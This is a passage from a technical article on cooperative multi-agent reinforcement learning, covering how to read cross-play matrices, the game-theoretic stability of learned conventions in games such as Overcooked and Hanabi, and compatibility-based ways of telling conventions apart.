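# Telling new equilibria from brittle behaviour in learned cooperative policies

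## Cooperative games, conventions and the meaning of a low cross-play score

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more programs learn by trial and error to do a task together for a shared reward. Such programs often do well with the partners they trained with and badly with other partners. Sometimes this happens because the task has several good solutions and different training runs settle on different ones, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. But a program can also fail with an unfamiliar partner because it is fragile, or because its training rewarded it for failing, and the scores look much the same in all these cases.

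### Games, policies and conventions

A common-payoff game is one in which every player receives the same reward, so no player can gain at another's expense. The games considered here run over many time steps. At each step, each player receives an observation, which may show only part of the game's state, and picks an action. The state and the actions together determine the reward and, possibly with some randomness, the next state. Such a game is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

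Much of the evidence comes from two of these games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted the first from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The second is the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a research benchmark. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and have a limited supply of hints to help them build five coloured stacks in the right order, for at most 25 points.

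A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its input is the player's history, meaning everything the player has observed and done so far, and its output is a probability for each available action. The return J(a, b) is the reward that policies a and b collect on average when they play together:

J(a, b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events and random choices, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some papers drop the discount and add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length. A best response to b is any policy a that maximizes J(a, b). If a and b are best responses to each other, they form an equilibrium.

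Two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each keeps left or keeps right, and they share a reward of 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they do not, so J(left, left) = J(right, right) = 1 and J(left, right) = 0. Keeping left is the best response to a driver who keeps left, and the same holds for the right, so the game has two equally good pure-strategy equilibria. Each is a convention, meaning one of several ways to solve a coordination problem, which works if all partners follow it. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes a convention in his sense as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls any joint policy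 a convention and keeps the term "equilibrium convention" for one in which neither player could score higher by switching to another policy.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

The standard way to train a cooperative policy is self-play, in which one learning algorithm controls both players and adjusts their policies to raise their joint return. In the driving game, a self-play run may end on the left or the right, and it earns the full reward of 1 either way. The self-play score is a policy's return with the partner it trained with, which is often a copy of itself. The cross-play score is the return when policies from separate training runs play together. The average self-play score in the driving game is 1. If each run is equally likely to end on either side, two runs match half the time, so the expected cross-play score is 0.5. The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score, which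 is 0.5 here.

In practice, researchers train several runs that differ only in random seed, play every policy with every other, and record the scores in a square table. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define a pair's score as the average over both seatings, since the first player's job differs from the second's in many games. Researchers can also pair policies from two different learning algorithms, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) treats as a separate measure, inter-algorithm cross-play.

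Suppose that three runs A, B and C of some game give this matrix (the numbers are invented):

| | with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| B | 17 | 19 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 21 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the self-play scores, which have a mean of 20. The other entries are cross-play scores with a mean of 7, so the gap is 13. The diagonal is worth checking first, because a run that scored 4 with its own copy would not have learned the game, and its low scores with others would need no further explanation. All three runs here pass that check. The individual cross-play scores are worth checking next, because no pair scores close to the mean of 7. A and B do almost as well with each other as with themselves, while C does badly with both. Without C, the mean self-play score would be 19.5, the mean cross-play score 17 and the gap 2.5, so a single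 run accounts for most of the original gap.

In real cross-play matrices, a low average can reflect general failure or the effect of one bad model. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi models with each of several methods and ran 10,000 games per pairing. Models trained with the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Leaving out the worst model raised the cross-play score only to 3.02, so the failure was general. A variant in which the models also learned to predict whether a card was playable scored 17.65 in cross-play. Removing one model raised this to 21.09, so much of the variant's gap between self-play and cross-play came from that model.

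Averages become more misleading when a few weak runs take part in many pairings. Wolski and colleagues found this in Yokai, a newer benchmark, where three of eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest. Eight seeds form 28 pairs, and 18 of those include at least one of the weak three. They therefore counted only one cross-play pairing per seed in the average.

### Why cooperative self-play leaves weaknesses alone

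In a competitive game, self-play exposes a policy's weaknesses. The opponent is a copy of the policy that earns more reward when the policy loses, so it learns to reach positions the policy handles badly. Training then returns to those positions until the policy handles them better. In a cooperative game, the copy shares the policy's reward and learns to avoid positions its partner handles badly. Those positions drop out of the training data, so the weaknesses remain. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, give this as the reason self-play produces brittle policies in cooperative games.

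A partner's mistakes also do more harm than an opponent's. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, a program chooses the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the common-payoff one, the program chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if both play well, but its partner blunders and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

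Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, may have many equilibria, but Bard and colleagues point out that these are interchangeable, so each player can take its part from a different equilibrium without doing worse. The equilibria of the driving game are not interchangeable, because a driver who follows the left-hand equilibrium will collide with one who follows the right-hand equilibrium.

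### Training with populations and adversaries

If self-play never supplies difficult partners, the obvious remedy is to supply them from outside. Population-based training does so in two stages. Researchers first train a pool of partner policies and then freeze them, which makes each one a fixed partner. They then train a generalist, a single policy that aims at the highest average return over the pool. For partners p₁ to pₘ, the generalist a maximises

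(1/m) × [J(a, p₁) + … + J(a, pₘ)]

The generalist has to work out which partner it has from that partner's behaviour, and it may score lower with any one partner than a specialist would, as Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) note in *ConventionPlay*. The best-known version is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. For Overcooked, they built the pool from 32 separate self-play runs to get different conventions, and saved each run at the start, middle and end of training to get different levels of skill.

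Carroll and colleagues use "population-based training" in another sense, in which a population trains together and the algorithm periodically replaces the worst members with altered copies of the best. This method is less useful as a source of unfamiliar partners because, as Strouse and colleagues observe, when all members of a population train with one another, their shared reward pushes them towards playing the same way.

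Separate runs may also reach similar solutions, so many methods add a diversity term to the first-stage objective. This term rewards a policy for being different from, or incompatible with, the others in the pool.

Adversarial training is a more direct method, in which one policy, the victim, learns to do the task while another, the adversary, earns reward when the victim fails. This is a good way to find and repair flaws in competitive games. Lauffer and colleagues show how it can fail in a cooperative game, using a small payoff matrix in which one of the adversary's actions yields −1 whatever the victim does. The adversary always takes that action. It also loses a point in the underlying game, but its training objective does not count that loss. The victim learns nothing, because none of its actions can change the result.

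Some diversity terms reward each new policy for scoring high with a copy of itself and low with the existing policies. Optimising this objective tends to produce a cross-play matrix with high entries on the diagonal and low entries elsewhere. Such a matrix shows that the optimisation succeeded, but it gives little evidence of whether the low scores come from new conventions or brittle behaviour.

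### Five explanations for one matrix

Many researchers read a large gap as a sign of conventions. Wolski and colleagues write that it reveals over-reliance on arbitrary conventions formed in training. Fukushima and Puphal acknowledge that a score drop doesn't show which convention the players used or where they used it, but they too take the drop to show that a convention existed. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *OvercookedV2* and name three possible causes: suboptimal policies, brittle policies, and conventions that really are incompatible. Sabotage is a fourth possible cause, identified in research on diversity terms, and research on symmetry adds a fifth, conventions that differ only in their labels. A cross-play matrix with high scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere therefore has at least five possible explanations.

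1. Poor training. Some runs never learned to play well, and a good average on the diagonal conceals them. When Bard and colleagues ran 50 independent two-player Hanabi runs, about a third stayed below 15 points and had apparently stopped improving. A policy could also owe a good self-play score to a partner that has adapted to its mistakes.

2. Unfamiliar states. A stranger brings about situations that never arise with the usual partner, and the policy has no sensible action for them, even though the two players' plans fit together. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook whose training partner always brought the onions from the right, and which may not react properly when a person brings them from the left. What a policy does in situations that never arise with its usual partner is its off-path behaviour. How much of the range of situations met at test time also came up in training is its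 state coverage.

3. Sabotage. The policy could cooperate with the stranger but acts against its own reward in the game in order to lower the score. For this it needs a handshake, an early action that reveals whether the partner is the usual one. In an Overcooked example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook leaves a plate in an odd place and ruins the game if its partner does not pick it up.

4. A relabelled old convention. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable as far as the rules go. Take a policy in which a hint about red means "play your newest card", and swap red with blue throughout. The new policy scores exactly as well with its own copy as the old one did, and the two may fail together, yet the plan is the same. Hu and colleagues call such a swap a symmetry of the game, and one of their examples is the choice between driving on the left and on the right. The two driving conventions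 are thus mirror images of each other. Much depends on whether the players share any labels. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models choose among identical levers, and each model sees the levers under its own shuffled numbering, because with common numbers the models could all settle on the same one.

5. A different stable convention. The two policies solve the game by different plans, neither of which is a relabelling of the other, and each is a best response to its own partner. Bard and colleagues found a pair that looks like this. One Hanabi policy used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, and another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

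More than one of these explanations can apply to the same matrix, or even to the same entry. In the invented matrix above, C's score of 21 with itself is evidence against only the crudest form of the first explanation.

### Why the cause matters

Researchers use cross-play matrices to choose test partners. Bard and colleagues recommend publishing one for any pool of held-out partners, to check that the pool is diverse. A pool of saboteurs would easily pass that check, but researchers would learn almost nothing from a policy's score with them about how it plays with partners who are trying to cooperate. A pool can also be too narrow. Hu and colleagues took a self-play Hanabi policy that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with policies that differed from it only in their seed. They then tested it with twenty members of a board game club, who were familiar with Hanabi but not experts. The average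 score was 9.15, and 85% of the games ended because the team ran out of lives. Another policy, which Hu and colleagues had trained to cope with relabelled partners, averaged 15.75 with the same people.

When training a generalist, how to treat policies with low cross-play scores depends on why they score low. Sriraman and colleagues group policies with similar rows in the cross-play matrix into conventions, then give every group equal weight in training, whatever its size. They measure compatibility only by return. Their own pool came from ordinary self-play, which gives a policy no reason to sabotage its partners. But they also say the method can be combined with diversity terms that reward incompatibility, and in a pool trained that way, a small cluster of saboteurs would receive as much weight as a real convention. Weak partners, however, can be worth keeping. When Strouse and colleagues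 removed the half-trained and untrained partners from their pool, the generalist's deliveries per episode fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a partner that imitated human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a randomly initialised one.

The cause of a low cross-play score matters most when someone claims that training has discovered a new way to play. The policy in question, called the candidate policy, typically scores high with a copy of itself and low with every previously known policy. Poor training, unfamiliar states and sabotage can all produce these scores without any discovery. A relabelled convention is a real solution, but the game's rules guarantee that it exists once anyone has found the original.

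## When a cooperative policy is part of a stable equilibrium

A candidate policy is part of an equilibrium if neither partner could do better by changing its behaviour alone. This condition is easy to meet in a game with a shared reward, and brittle policies and saboteurs often meet it too. Game theorists have stricter notions of stability that exclude some of these policies.

### Nash equilibrium with a shared reward

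Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. For policies a and b, it means that

J(a′, b) ≤ J(a, b) for every a′, and J(a, b′) ≤ J(a, b) for every b′

Suppose that policies a and b earn a return J(a, b) that no other pair of policies in the game can exceed. Then J(a′, b) ≤ J(a, b) for every a′, and J(a, b′) ≤ J(a, b) for every b′, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, call this point obvious and credit it to the economists Marschak and Radner (1972). But J(a, b) depends only on the situations that a and b reach together. If someone replaced b's behaviour in every other situation with random actions or deliberate sabotage, the pair would still earn M and still be an equilibrium.

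If J(a, b) is ε below M, neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone, so a pair that scores close to the maximum is close to equilibrium. The Hanabi models that Hu and colleagues trained with the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 23.97 of 25 points in self-play, so replacing one of the two players could have added at most 1.03 points on average. These models were close to equilibrium with their own copies, even though their cross-play scores were very low.

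Self-play can also end in an equilibrium whose return is far below the maximum. Suppose both players use one shared policy, and training has reached a local optimum, where no small change to that policy raises the return. Emmons and colleagues prove that the policy and its copy then form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone, even by a large change. If one player could gain by switching to some action x, suppose both players shift a small probability δ towards x. The chance that this alters exactly one player's action is proportional to δ, while the chance that it alters both is proportional to δ². For small enough δ, nearly all the changes affect only one player, and those changes raise the return on average. The small shift therefore raises the return, which contradicts the assumption that the shared policy was a local optimum.

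The theorem assumes that the players are interchangeable, which holds if seats are assigned at random. It also assumes that each player can freely adjust the probability of any complete plan. A neural network meets the second condition only roughly, and Emmons and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to check how close a trained policy is to a local optimum. Still, the Hanabi runs of Bard and colleagues that stalled below 15 points may well have reached poor equilibria.

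### What Lewis adds

Not every equilibrium is a convention, nor is every regularity in a group's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, but these are not conventions. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis also required a coordination problem. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* describes this as a situation with at least two coordination equilibria, in which the players care much more about reaching one of them than about which one they reach.

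A coordination equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player would be better off if any one player, themselves included, had acted differently. For players with separate interests, this is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. When players share a reward, the two conditions are equivalent, because a change that does not help the player who makes it does not help the others either.

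The economist H. Peyton Young condenses the rest of Lewis's account in *The Economics of Convention* (1996), which defines a convention as behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing, so that each person has good reason to conform when everyone else plans to. A trained policy has no expectations in the ordinary sense, so only the part about payoffs applies to it. Following the plan must be better than departing from it while the partner follows it, and the game must have another plan with the same property. If a game has only one good solution, training runs that find it have solved the game without adopting a convention. How much two plans must differ to count as distinct is a separate problem.

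### Strict equilibria and coin tosses

Having good reason to conform is more than a Nash equilibrium guarantees, since a Nash equilibrium only ensures that departing from the plan does not help. In a strict equilibrium, departing does harm:

J(a′, b) < J(a, b) for every a′ other than a, and J(a, b′) < J(a, b) for every b′ other than b

Both conventions in the driving game are strict, because a driver who changes sides alone turns a reward of 1 into 0. But the game has another equilibrium. Suppose that the first driver keeps left with probability p and the second with probability q. They pass safely if they make the same choice, so the return is

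U(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If both drivers toss a fair coin, the expected return is 0.5. If only the first driver stops tossing, the expected return is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. Neither driver can gain by changing policy alone, so tossing coins is a Nash equilibrium.

The coin-tossing equilibrium is also unstable. When the second driver keeps left with probability q = 0.5, any mixture is a best response for the first driver. If q rises slightly to 0.5 + δ, the first driver earns 0.5 + δ by always keeping left and 0.5 − δ by always keeping right, so always keeping left becomes the only best response. If both drivers lean left by δ, the return rises to 0.5 + 2δ². Two coin-tossing policies from separate runs would score 0.5 both with themselves and with each other, so the gap between the two scores would be zero even though neither policy has learned to coordinate.

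Self-play tends to move away from this equilibrium if the policy accidentally favours one action, but training gets stuck more easily when the players should take different actions. Emmons and colleagues describe two driverless taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis get a return of 2 if they split up and 1 if both serve the same group, so they average 1.5 if each tosses a fair coin. If they share a policy that chooses one group with probability 0.5 + δ, the average drops to 1.5 − 2δ², so a learning algorithm that keeps their policies identical will settle on the coin toss. Retraining only one taxi doesn't help either, because the return rises only if the two taxis favour different groups.

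This happens fairly often in games with no special structure. Emmons and colleagues show that, except in games with certain ties in their payoffs, the best shared policy withstands small joint changes of this sort only if it involves no randomness. They then generated games with random payoffs, for two to five players with two to five actions each. The best shared policy involved randomness in 36% to 60% of these games, depending on the size of the game. It never needed randomness in games where the highest payoffs required everyone to pick the same action. A policy that can react to its surroundings can also avoid randomness. For example, two cooks in Overcooked stand in different places, so a single policy can send them to different jobs.

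A strict equilibrium is not always the best one. Emmons and colleagues give an example with ten robots, each of which picks one of three actions. They earn 1 if all ten pick the first action, slightly more than 1 if exactly one picks the second and the other nine pick the third, and 0 otherwise. The robots are in a strict equilibrium when all ten pick the first action, because any robot that switched alone would reduce the reward to 0. A training run that reached this equilibrium would have found a stable convention, even if researchers already knew the slightly better one.

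Strictness works well for games with one simultaneous choice, but it is too demanding for longer games. A policy that differs from a only in situations that never arise with b earns the same return with b, so the inequality above fails even when the players' behaviour in ordinary play is very stable.

### Stability in situations that never arise

Here is an invented kitchen game. The first cook puts an onion on either the near counter or the far counter. If the onion is on the near counter, the second cook makes soup and both earn 3. If it is on the far counter, the second cook can fetch it, which takes longer and earns both of them 2, or wait, which earns them nothing. The second cook's policy is a plan for the far counter:

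| | Fetch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 3 |
| Far | 2 | 0 |

Near and Wait together earn 3, the maximum, so they are a Nash equilibrium. A partner that always uses the near counter gives the second cook no reason to learn Fetch, so a stranger who uses the far counter will get no soup.

Subgame perfection rules this out. A subgame is everything that follows from a point at which all players know exactly what has happened so far. A pair of policies is subgame perfect if it plays a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those it never reaches. In symbols, let J_h(a, b) be the expected return from point h onwards. Then

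J_h(a′, b) ≤ J_h(a, b) and J_h(a, b′) ≤ J_h(a, b)

must hold for all a′ and b′, at every h where a subgame begins. In the kitchen game, one subgame begins when the onion lands on the far counter. Fetching earns 2 there and waiting earns 0, so Near and Wait fail the test, while Near and Fetch pass it.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 but later found it insufficient, because difficulties can remain in the unreached parts of a game (Selten, 1975, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*). One reason is hidden information. In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards, so hardly any point after the deal counts as the start of a subgame, and subgame perfection places little constraint on off-path behaviour.

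Selten's replacement, now usually called trembling-hand perfection, allows for occasional slips by the players. Take a sequence of slightly noisy policies a₁, a₂, … that approaches a, and another, b₁, b₂, …, that approaches b. At every decision, the noisy policies give each available action some positive probability. The pair (a, b) is trembling-hand perfect if, for some such sequences, every choice that a and b prescribe remains optimal against the noisy policies. Because slips can lead to any situation, the definition takes into account what a and b prescribe in all of them.

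Suppose the first cook in the kitchen game slips and uses the far counter with probability ε. Fetch then earns 3(1 − ε) + 2ε on average, while Wait earns 3(1 − ε). Fetch is better however small ε is, so Wait cannot be part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Selten showed that every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect, but that the reverse does not hold. He also showed that any finite game has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did.

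Policies in reinforcement learning make slips when they try random actions to explore, but this does not guarantee that training will find a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. In the theory, a situation affects which policy is optimal if it has any positive probability, whereas a learning algorithm needs to visit the situation often enough to learn from it. A situation that arises only after three slips in a row, each with a probability of 1%, occurs about once in a million attempts, and many algorithms explore less as training goes on. A policy can therefore score almost perfectly with its partner and still have a bad plan for such a situation, even though the fully optimised policy would have a good one.

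### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

Some notions of stability compare equilibria with each other and select one. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which the hunters have separate rewards. In a version that Bokrantz uses in an essay on Young's work, each hunter goes after a stag or a hare. The table gives the first hunter's payoff, then the second's:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
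| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, and both hunting stag gives the higher payoff. But if a hunter expects the other to hunt stag with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q from hunting stag and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only if q is above 2/3. A hunter with no idea what the other will do might set q to 1/2, which gives an expected payoff of 2.5 for hare and 2 for stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against such an even mixture, which here is both hunting hare.

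Stochastic stability gives a similar answer, based on how populations learn. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who meet repeatedly, respond to a sample of what others did in the past, and occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at certain equilibria, which Young calls stochastically stable. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a related model with a finite population and recurrent random mutations.

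A rough calculation with a hundred hunters, each responding to what the group did last time, shows how the selection works. If all of them hunt stag, at least 34 must make mistakes at once to push the share of stag hunters below 2/3, where hare becomes the better choice. Moving the group from hare to stag takes at least 67 simultaneous mistakes. When mistakes are rare, 34 at once is far more likely than 67, so over the long run the group hunts hare nearly all the time. *The Evolution of Conventions* notes that stochastic stability and risk dominance essentially agree in games with two players and two actions but can differ in larger games.

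A shared reward removes the stag hunt's conflict between higher payoff and lower risk. Suppose two players each receive x if both choose A, y if both choose B and m if they differ, with x > y > m. Against a partner who picks A or B with equal probability, A yields (x + m)/2 on average and B yields (y + m)/2, so the higher-payoff equilibrium is always the risk-dominant one. This agrees with a result of Mailath and colleagues, whose model selects the higher-payoff equilibrium whenever both actions have the same worst-case payoff, which here is m.

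These criteria are therefore less useful than they look for judging whether a trained policy has found a new convention. They don't identify which of two equally good conventions is the stable one, as with driving on the left and on the right. They would also reject a real convention if its payoff were slightly lower than another's, as in the game with ten robots. And they describe a population that keeps adjusting, which a frozen policy does not do. A frozen policy's mistakes are also unevenly spread, since it errs more in situations it has rarely seen. If mistakes are more common under one convention than under another, the model may select a different equilibrium.

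### A two-stage handshake game

A handshake can pass even the trembling-hand test, as a small invented game shows. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a policy can use its very first action as a handshake and know by the second time step whether it has its usual partner. The game below has just those two steps. Both players first send a signal, a or b, which has no effect on the reward. Each sees both signals and then chooses Work or Idle. The shared reward depends only on this second choice:

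| | Work | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | −1 |
| Idle | −1 | 0 |

A policy called Handshake-a signals a and works only if both players signalled a. It earns the maximum of 10 when paired with a copy of itself, so the two copies form a Nash equilibrium.

These policies also form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Each of the four possible pairs of signals begins a subgame. If both players have signalled a, both work, and a player who idled instead would lower the reward from 10 to −1. After any other pair of signals, both idle, and a player who worked instead would lower the reward from 0 to −1. Working together and idling together are therefore both strict equilibria of the second stage. In the first stage, a player who signalled b instead would lower the reward from 10 to 0.

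If the partner works with probability q, working earns 10q − (1 − q) on average and idling earns −q, so working is better only if q is above 1/12. Suppose players slip with probability 1% at every decision. After mismatched signals, the partner intends to idle and works only by accident, so working earns −0.89 and idling −0.01. Idling remains better for any slip probability below 1/12. Signalling a also remains optimal, because with a slip probability of ε, two players who intend to work earn 10(1 − 2ε) more than two who intend to idle. Handshake-a is therefore trembling-hand perfect with its own copy.

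The policy can also be paired with two other partners. Handshake-b signals b and works only if both players signalled b. Always-Work signals b and works regardless of the signals. Each also forms a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium with a copy of itself.

| | Handshake-a | Handshake-b | Always-Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake-a | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Handshake-b | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always-Work | −1 | 10 | 10 |

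Handshake-a and Handshake-b are the same policy with the two signals swapped, and both can do the job. When they are paired, both idle, and each is right to idle given that the other does. When Handshake-a is paired with Always-Work, it would earn 10 by working too, but it idles and they get −1. The trembling-hand test does not detect this failure because it covers only partners that are slightly noisy versions of Handshake-a's own copy. Passing the test does not guarantee competence either, since two players that idle after every pair of signals also pass, with a score of 0.

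The result depends on the penalty for working alone. If working alone earns 0 instead of −1, idling together is still an equilibrium of the second stage, but it is no longer strict, because switching to work doesn't lower a player's payoff. If a partner works by accident with probability ε after mismatched signals, working earns 10ε on average and idling earns 0. Working is better however small ε is, so trembles exclude Handshake-a and every other policy that ever idles on purpose. The remaining policies work after every pair of signals, so any two of them earn 10 together and the gap disappears.

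Selten's idea has two versions, and the difference can matter in games like this. Players may slip separately at each decision, as above, or once when choosing a complete policy. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that slips of the second kind rule out every weakly dominated policy. A policy is weakly dominated if some other policy never does worse and sometimes does better. Slips at each decision do not always rule out such policies. When no payoff is deducted for working, both versions exclude Handshake-a, because a policy that signals a and always works never does worse and does better with a partner such as Always-Work.

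If a player can get something done alone, weaker tests are enough. Suppose that a lone worker earns 5 for both, as might happen in a kitchen where one cook can make and deliver soup without help. Idling together is then not an equilibrium of the second stage at all. The table shows which tests Handshake-a passes with its own copy:

| Reward when only one player works | Nash | Subgame perfect | Trembling-hand perfect |
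|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| 5 | passes | fails | fails |

Handshake-a passes all three tests in theory with even a tiny penalty for working alone, but the margin is thin. If the team loses 0.1 when only one agent works, idling after mismatched signals is the right choice only if the partner works by accident less than about 1% of the time. Exploration noise during training could easily exceed that rate, so a learning algorithm might abandon the handshake even though it passes the tests.

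Stability is thus necessary for a new convention but not sufficient. If a candidate and its usual partner are not close to a Nash equilibrium, one of them could do clearly better by changing its behaviour, so their behaviour would not last if both kept learning. But when working alone carries a penalty, Handshake-a passes every test in the table and still refuses to work with a partner with whom it could have earned 10. Lauffer and colleagues impose a looser condition during training, that a policy be a best response to at least one possible partner. Handshake-a meets this too, because it is a best response to its own copy.

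## When two conventions are different

While stability concerns a policy and its own partner, novelty depends on how a candidate compares with the policies researchers already have. Judging novelty therefore requires a rule for deciding when two policies follow different conventions. The obvious rule, comparing what the policies do, works badly.

### Different actions, same convention

Sarkar and colleagues describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work the same way but take different routes around the kitchen. If a cook from one team is paired with a cook from the other, they score as well as before, because neither route gets in the partner's way. The teams are therefore interchangeable to a partner, even though their actions differ at many steps.

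Some diversity terms would still treat these teams as different. This approach, called statistical diversity, compares the policies' behaviour and ignores the reward. One method, ADAP, adds a penalty to the training loss of a pool of policies:

average over states and pairs of policies of exp(−KL(π₁(s) ‖ π₂(s)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If two policies choose their actions with the same probabilities, KL is 0 and the penalty is 1. As their choices diverge, the penalty falls towards 0. Trajectory Diversity, a related method, compares whole sequences of states and actions but has the same limitation.

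Sarkar and colleagues built a small game, Blind Bandits, to show the consequences. Two players each choose left (L) or right (R) k times without seeing each other's choices. They earn a reward S if the first player starts with L and the second ends with L. They earn a different reward, G, if the first player plays R once and then only L, while the second plays only L until a final R. They earn nothing for any other combination.

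With k = 3 there are 64 combinations, of which 16 earn S and one earns G. Any first player from the S group can play with any second player from it, so all 16 belong to one convention. None of them works with the G convention. The amount of difference in behaviour is a misleading guide here:

| First player, second player | Reward | Choices that differ from LLL, LLL | Reward after swapping partners with LLL, LLL |
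|---|---|---|---|
| LRR, RRL | S | 4 of 6 | S |
| RLL, LLR | G | 2 of 6 | 0 |

Sarkar and colleagues trained two conventions at a time with the ADAP penalty, using ten random seeds. In almost every run, both conventions ended up earning S. A heavier penalty only sometimes produced G, and it made training unstable. Training favours S because the partner acts almost at random early on. Starting with L then earns S/2 on average, while starting with R and choosing at random afterwards earns G/32, so L earns more unless G is more than 16 times S. The penalty doesn't remove this advantage, because conventions within the S group can differ from each other in many ways.

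They then rewarded the second convention for its self-play score minus its cross-play score with the first. If the first convention earns S, another S policy gets S − S = 0, while the G policy gets G − 0 = G. The second convention consistently converged to G. The players never see each other's actions, so no policy can recognise a stranger and sabotage it. The low cross-play score here therefore reflects two incompatible plans.

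Statistical diversity can also reward incompetence, since a policy that plays badly behaves differently from one that plays well. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, average scores ranged from 0 to 4.97 in the ADAP pool and from 4.92 to 5.99 in the pool from CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' own method.

### Compatibility as the criterion

The alternative is to compare policies by how well they play together. In the April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues define conventions with two margins, ε and δ, where δ is larger than ε. Any two policies a and b in the same convention must satisfy

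J(a, b) ≥ min(J(a, a), J(b, b)) − ε

and any two policies from different conventions must satisfy

J(a, b) ≤ min(J(a, a), J(b, b)) − δ

Policies in one convention thus lose at most ε when they swap partners, measured against the weaker self-play score, and policies from different conventions lose at least δ. Here is an invented matrix for four policies:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
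| B | 18 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

A and B score 18 together, 2 below their self-play scores. C and D score 14 together, also 2 below theirs. Of the pairs that cross the two groups, A and D lose the least, scoring 2 together, which is 14 below the weaker self-play score of 16. The matrix therefore contains two conventions, {A, B} and {C, D}, with ε = 2 and any δ up to 14.

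The choice of margins can change whether two groups count as separate conventions. If A and C scored 8 together, the same two groups would count as separate only with a δ of 8 or less. Some matrices have no solution. Suppose D could recognise and follow its partner's convention, scoring 17 with A and B while still scoring 14 with C. D would then be compatible with both groups, but the groups would remain incompatible with each other, so no assignment of D would satisfy both conditions with the margins above. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that real populations may not divide cleanly, and they check the incompatibility between groups empirically.

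The October 2026 version of the paper drops the margins and allows conventions to overlap, so an adaptive policy can belong to several. But Sriraman and colleagues still assign each policy to just one when they look for conventions in a trained pool, using either of two methods.

One way to tell conventions apart is to cluster the rows of the cross-play matrix X. Each row lists a policy's scores with every partner, so policies with similar rows do well and badly with the same partners. After scaling the scores by the game's reward range, Sriraman and colleagues compute the similarity of policies i and j as exp(−‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖²), where ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ is the distance between their rows. They then apply spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items by their pairwise similarities. In the matrix above, with scores divided by 20, the similarity is 0.98 between A and B and between C and D, and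 below 0.09 for every other pair.

The other way is to factorise the matrix as X ≈ ZWZᵀ. Z has a row for each policy and a column for each convention, and its entries say how strongly the policy belongs to the convention. W is a diagonal matrix whose entries w₁, w₂ and so on are the returns when two followers of the same convention meet. The predicted score for policies i and j is

Zᵢ₁w₁Zⱼ₁ + Zᵢ₂w₂Zⱼ₂ + …

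Gradient descent adjusts Z and W to make the squared errors small, while a temperature setting gradually pushes each policy towards a single convention. For the matrix above, the result would be close to this:

| | Convention 1 (w₁ = 19) | Convention 2 (w₂ = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
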